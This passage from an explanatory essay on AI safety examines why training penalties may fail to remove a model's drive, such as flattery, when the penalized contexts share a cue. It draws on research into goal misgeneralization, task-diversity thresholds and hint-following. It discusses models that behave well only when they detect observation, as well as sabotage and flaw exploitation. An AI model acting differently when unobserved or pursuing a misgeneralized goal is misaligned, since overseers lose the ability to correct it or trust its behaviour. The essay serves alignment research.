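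*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives a simpler and more discouraging count of the environments needed. In its model, some features have the same relationship to the answer in every environment, and dₑ others have a relationship that changes with the environment. If the data are a linear mixture of these features and the learner has unlimited examples from each environment, IRM succeeds with more than dₑ environments and otherwise relies on the features whose relationship changes.

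With too few training environments, a learner can combine the changing features into a weighted mixture that is equally informative in all of them. Each feature adds one unknown weight, and each environment adds one equation the weights must satisfy. With two features and two environments, a solution exists, but a third environment normally rules it out. Such a mixture also lowers the training loss, because it carries real information about the training data, so training favors it. By this count, if penalized contexts differ in 1,000 incidental features, ruling out these mixtures takes at least 1,001 contexts, and more examples from the first 1,000 cannot replace the last one.

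The later *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm that needs far fewer environments. In each round, it takes a fresh group of environments and removes features whose statistics differ within the group. A misleading mixture that happens to pass in one group is unlikely to pass in the next. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of incidental features, so going from a thousand features to a million roughly doubles it. Like the earlier result, this one assumes linear mixing and unlimited examples, but it also assumes that the incidental features vary partly at random from one environment to the next.

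The lower count can't be assumed to apply to penalty training, which normally pools its contexts. Chen and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, ordinary training on pooled data can do worse than chance in new environments until there are more training environments than incidental features. The other methods also have limits. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) presents a regression method whose guarantee requires at least one more environment than there are incidental dimensions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes cases in which IRM yields the worse of two stable solutions even though the environments are varied enough.

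All these counts depend on linearity, which language models lack. For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses the right features near the training environments and the wrong ones everywhere else. The share of training data on which it differs from the correct predictor is at most

exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

where ε sets the size of the region around each training environment. With 1,000 changing features and ε = 1.5, that is about 3 examples in 100 trillion, so no realistic test on familiar contexts would reveal the difference. The counterpart for a drive would be a model that is honest in every context resembling its training and flatters in all others. The construction proves only that such a solution exists and fits the data, and training might never find it. But it does mean that no count of environments can guarantee success in the nonlinear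 case unless they roughly cover the space of possible ones.

### A coin at the end of the level

Experiments with game-playing agents give more reason for hope. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

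A program generates the levels of CoinRun, so the agent had already practiced on a wide range of layouts. The researchers concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". When they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it, and a higher percentage helped further. The levels with a randomly placed coin are separating examples, because running to the right is no longer the same as collecting the coin.

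Training on a large number of levels had little effect when they all shared the same pattern. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent that trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end. On levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent got it 59.1 percent of the time. A program that just moved and jumped to the right got it 55.5 percent of the time, and the trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

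The separating levels didn't have to cover every position either. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. Rosenfeld's construction shows that nobody can count on this kind of extrapolation. The result was less favorable in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

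*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest share of separating levels, where the intended and wrong goals conflict, that is enough to teach the intended goal in three maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10 percent in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third. The paper also proves that a small enough share can fail. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent with the wrong goal loses nothing in levels where the goals agree and at most 1 in each level where they conflict, so its average loss is at most α, the share of levels with a conflict. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore end with the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε.

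Developers can raise the share of separating levels by searching for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary, a second program that favors levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret exactly where the goals conflict. In the game with cheese in a corner, every version of this method succeeded when 1 percent of levels were separating, instead of 10 percent. The strongest version succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it required the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in one game.

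A similar search would look for the contexts in which a model flatters most and penalize it there. It would run into the same difficulty, because the grader has to recognize flattery in unusual contexts. The percentages don't carry over, because these agents learned their goals from the beginning with the separating levels mixed in, whereas penalties have to change a drive that a model already has. In the ship-trading experiments by Baines and colleagues, which are closer to that case, the effect of 2 percent depended heavily on which motive the examples favored.

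### Thresholds in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how the amount and variety of training data interact. They studied in-context learning, where a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights that determined the output for a given input, apart from noise. The model saw up to 16 inputs with their noisy outputs and had to predict the output for each new input.

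A model could solve the training tasks by memorizing all the lists and working out which one fit the prompt, or by learning ridge regression, which works for any list. With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved as if they had memorized the lists, and they did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved toward ridge regression, even though the total amount of training data stayed at 128 million sequences.

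The researchers then increased the amount of data without adding tasks. With about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, more data made the models' answers less like those of the general method, but above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it made them more similar. With 16,384 tasks, a model had already seen nearly 8,000 sequences from each task. So more data strengthened whichever solution the variety of tasks favored, and below the threshold it worsened performance on new tasks.

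Above the threshold, the models kept using the general method even though memorizing would have fit the training data better. This supports the reply that appeals to diverse training.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. It was lower in a smaller model, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and stronger weight decay also lowered it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such thresholds as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. This trade-off is similar to the break-even number for exceptions.

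How different the training tasks are from one another matters, as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes models trained on tasks drawn from a cap on a sphere of possible tasks. The models handled tasks far outside the cap only once its edge was about 120 degrees from its center, where 180 degrees would cover the whole sphere. This threshold was about the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

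More recent work describes what happens during training. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises as training continues if there are few tasks, and falls steadily if there are many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical level of diversity above which a model learns the general solution and never memorizes.

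All these models learned a skill from scratch. Researchers drew the new tasks from the same mathematical family as the training tasks, and no cue distinguished the two. If the penalized contexts share a cue, penalizing the AI in far more of them than such a threshold requires could still leave the drive intact, because a rule based on the cue is also a general solution.

### More variety in the same amount of data

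Fine-tuning studies on language models have also varied the diversity of the data while holding the amount fixed. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compares training sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. Larger sets generally produced better models, but some smaller sets with more varied wording in the responses produced better models than larger, more uniform ones.

Variety doesn't always help. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports that on question answering, a model with a billion parameters first improved and then got worse as its AI-written training data became more diverse. A model about an eighth of that size only got worse. This is relevant to penalties because developers often use AI to write their safety scenarios. Testing early can also mislead. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models trained on highly varied text were less accurate at recalling facts at first but later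 overtook the others, so an early test would have made uniform data look better.

These studies varied wording and subject matter in general, but did not test which differences separate the intended lesson from a rival one. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did so in *Stable but Wrong*. They selected chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been scanned from the front and every healthy one from the back. A model reached 97.9 percent accuracy on images with the same pattern and about 40 percent when the pattern was reversed. In two other settings, an image classifier and a simulated search for scientific discoveries, they tried to correct a similar error with a fixed amount of new data, and data aimed at the error worked better than general data. They had to know the error beforehand, and they don't offer a way to discover unknown ones.

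Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied a form of sycophancy in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two language models to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The training varied the topics, with 1,213 questions from four collections, but always placed the hint before the question.

All four training methods made the models follow misleading hints less. When the hint came at the front of the test question, each method reduced this behavior by at least 80 percent. When the hint came after the answer options, two of the methods reduced it by only 14 to 28 percent. New wordings made little difference as long as the hint stayed in front. The hint's position had become a cue, which testing more topics or phrasings would not have revealed. Training with hints in several positions changed where the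 correction worked.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the models stopped following correct hints about as much as wrong ones. The training had mostly taught them to ignore hints, which is simpler than judging them. To train against flattery, developers would similarly need to include examples in which praise is deserved.

### Situations that training cannot include

Some separating examples seem impossible to collect, because a behavior can be penalized only if a person or a program observes it. If a model can tell when it is unobserved, every penalized context contains the cue that it is being observed, and M in the illustration stays at zero.

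New abilities raise a similar problem. Developers can't penalize a model for exploiting a security flaw that it isn't yet able to find. A later version that can find the flaw will have a new opportunity, and possibly a new incentive, to exploit it. Yudkowsky's happiness-maximizing AI went wrong repeatedly for this reason.

In work on game agents, Langosco and colleagues also point out that an agent may meet the situations that distinguish its goal from the intended one only after training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in those situations once they have identified them and that the reward there is reliable. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, expect that safety training will always miss some surprising failures, and propose monitors that flag unfamiliar situations.

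One reply is that a model can only act on what it can detect, so a training example can be useful even if the model is being observed, as long as nothing in the example reveals this. Developers can build scenarios from real conversations and real code, with working tools and no sign of a grader, and penalize bad behavior there. As far as the model can tell, such a context lacks the cue, so it counts toward M. Developers can also imitate some future abilities. For example, they could give a model a working password or a ready-made exploit before it can obtain either on its own, and see whether it misuses them.

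This probably narrows the gap, but how much depends on the model. A more capable model may notice details that its developers overlooked, and each one it notices gives it the cue in a context that was meant to lack it. Some situations are also hard to fake convincingly. A model that controls a real power grid can check whether the lights go out, and developers can't let it do harm there just to penalize it afterwards.

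The other reply is that a drive weakened in ordinary contexts would be weaker in these situations too, as with the flattery of heads of state. The agent that learned to collect coins from the rightmost fifth of the level never practiced on coins at the left. But this reply assumes that training weakened the drive, which is the question at issue, and a failure is hardest to see in the unobserved case. The best available evidence would come from held-out contexts that become gradually more realistic. A model whose flattery stays low as the signs of a test disappear is more likely to have a weaker drive than one whose flattery rises.

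### Why no formula gives a sufficient number

A formula for how much variety is needed would require inputs that nobody can supply for a frontier model. The theory of environments relies on a count of incidental features, and no one knows how many features distinguish a chat from a coding task inside a large language model. Even if someone did, the theory's results hold only for linear problems. Experiments on task diversity avoid this by measuring the threshold directly, but the threshold changed with task difficulty, model size and weight decay. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks. The model may treat two hundred contexts on a developer's list as two hundred distinct contexts or as only five.

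The rival cues are also unknown, and counting examples doesn't show which of them a model will learn. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to search the web for factual questions and run Python code for math problems. When some of the factual questions in training carried a meaningless tag, adding that tag to math problems increased unnecessary searches, by 39.2 points on one set of problems. The researchers then put code-related tags in the math problems instead, in the same proportions, but these tags had almost no effect on one set of factual questions. A formula based on the makeup of the data would have predicted the same result for both arrangements. The agent had been getting steadily better at search and hardly any better at math, which may be why it learned one cue and not the other.

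If training in other contexts rewards a drive, most of it can survive the penalties. A frontier model goes through many stages of training for many purposes, and its developers may not know which stages reward the drive.

Finally, how much variety and data is enough depends on how much misbehavior people can accept. If a model still flatters users harmfully in one conversation in a million, it will do so about a thousand times in a billion conversations. That might be tolerable for flattery, but even one case of sabotage could be too many.

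Developers can measure the effect of variety in a particular model by adding penalized contexts in steps. One run would add new topics while keeping a suspected cue, and another would add contexts without the cue. After each step, developers would test the model in other contexts that lack the cue. If new topics stop reducing the behavior in these tests but contexts without the cue continue to reduce it, the model had learned to suppress the behavior when the cue was present, and the drive remained. The results would apply only to that model, that drive and the cues developers thought to remove.
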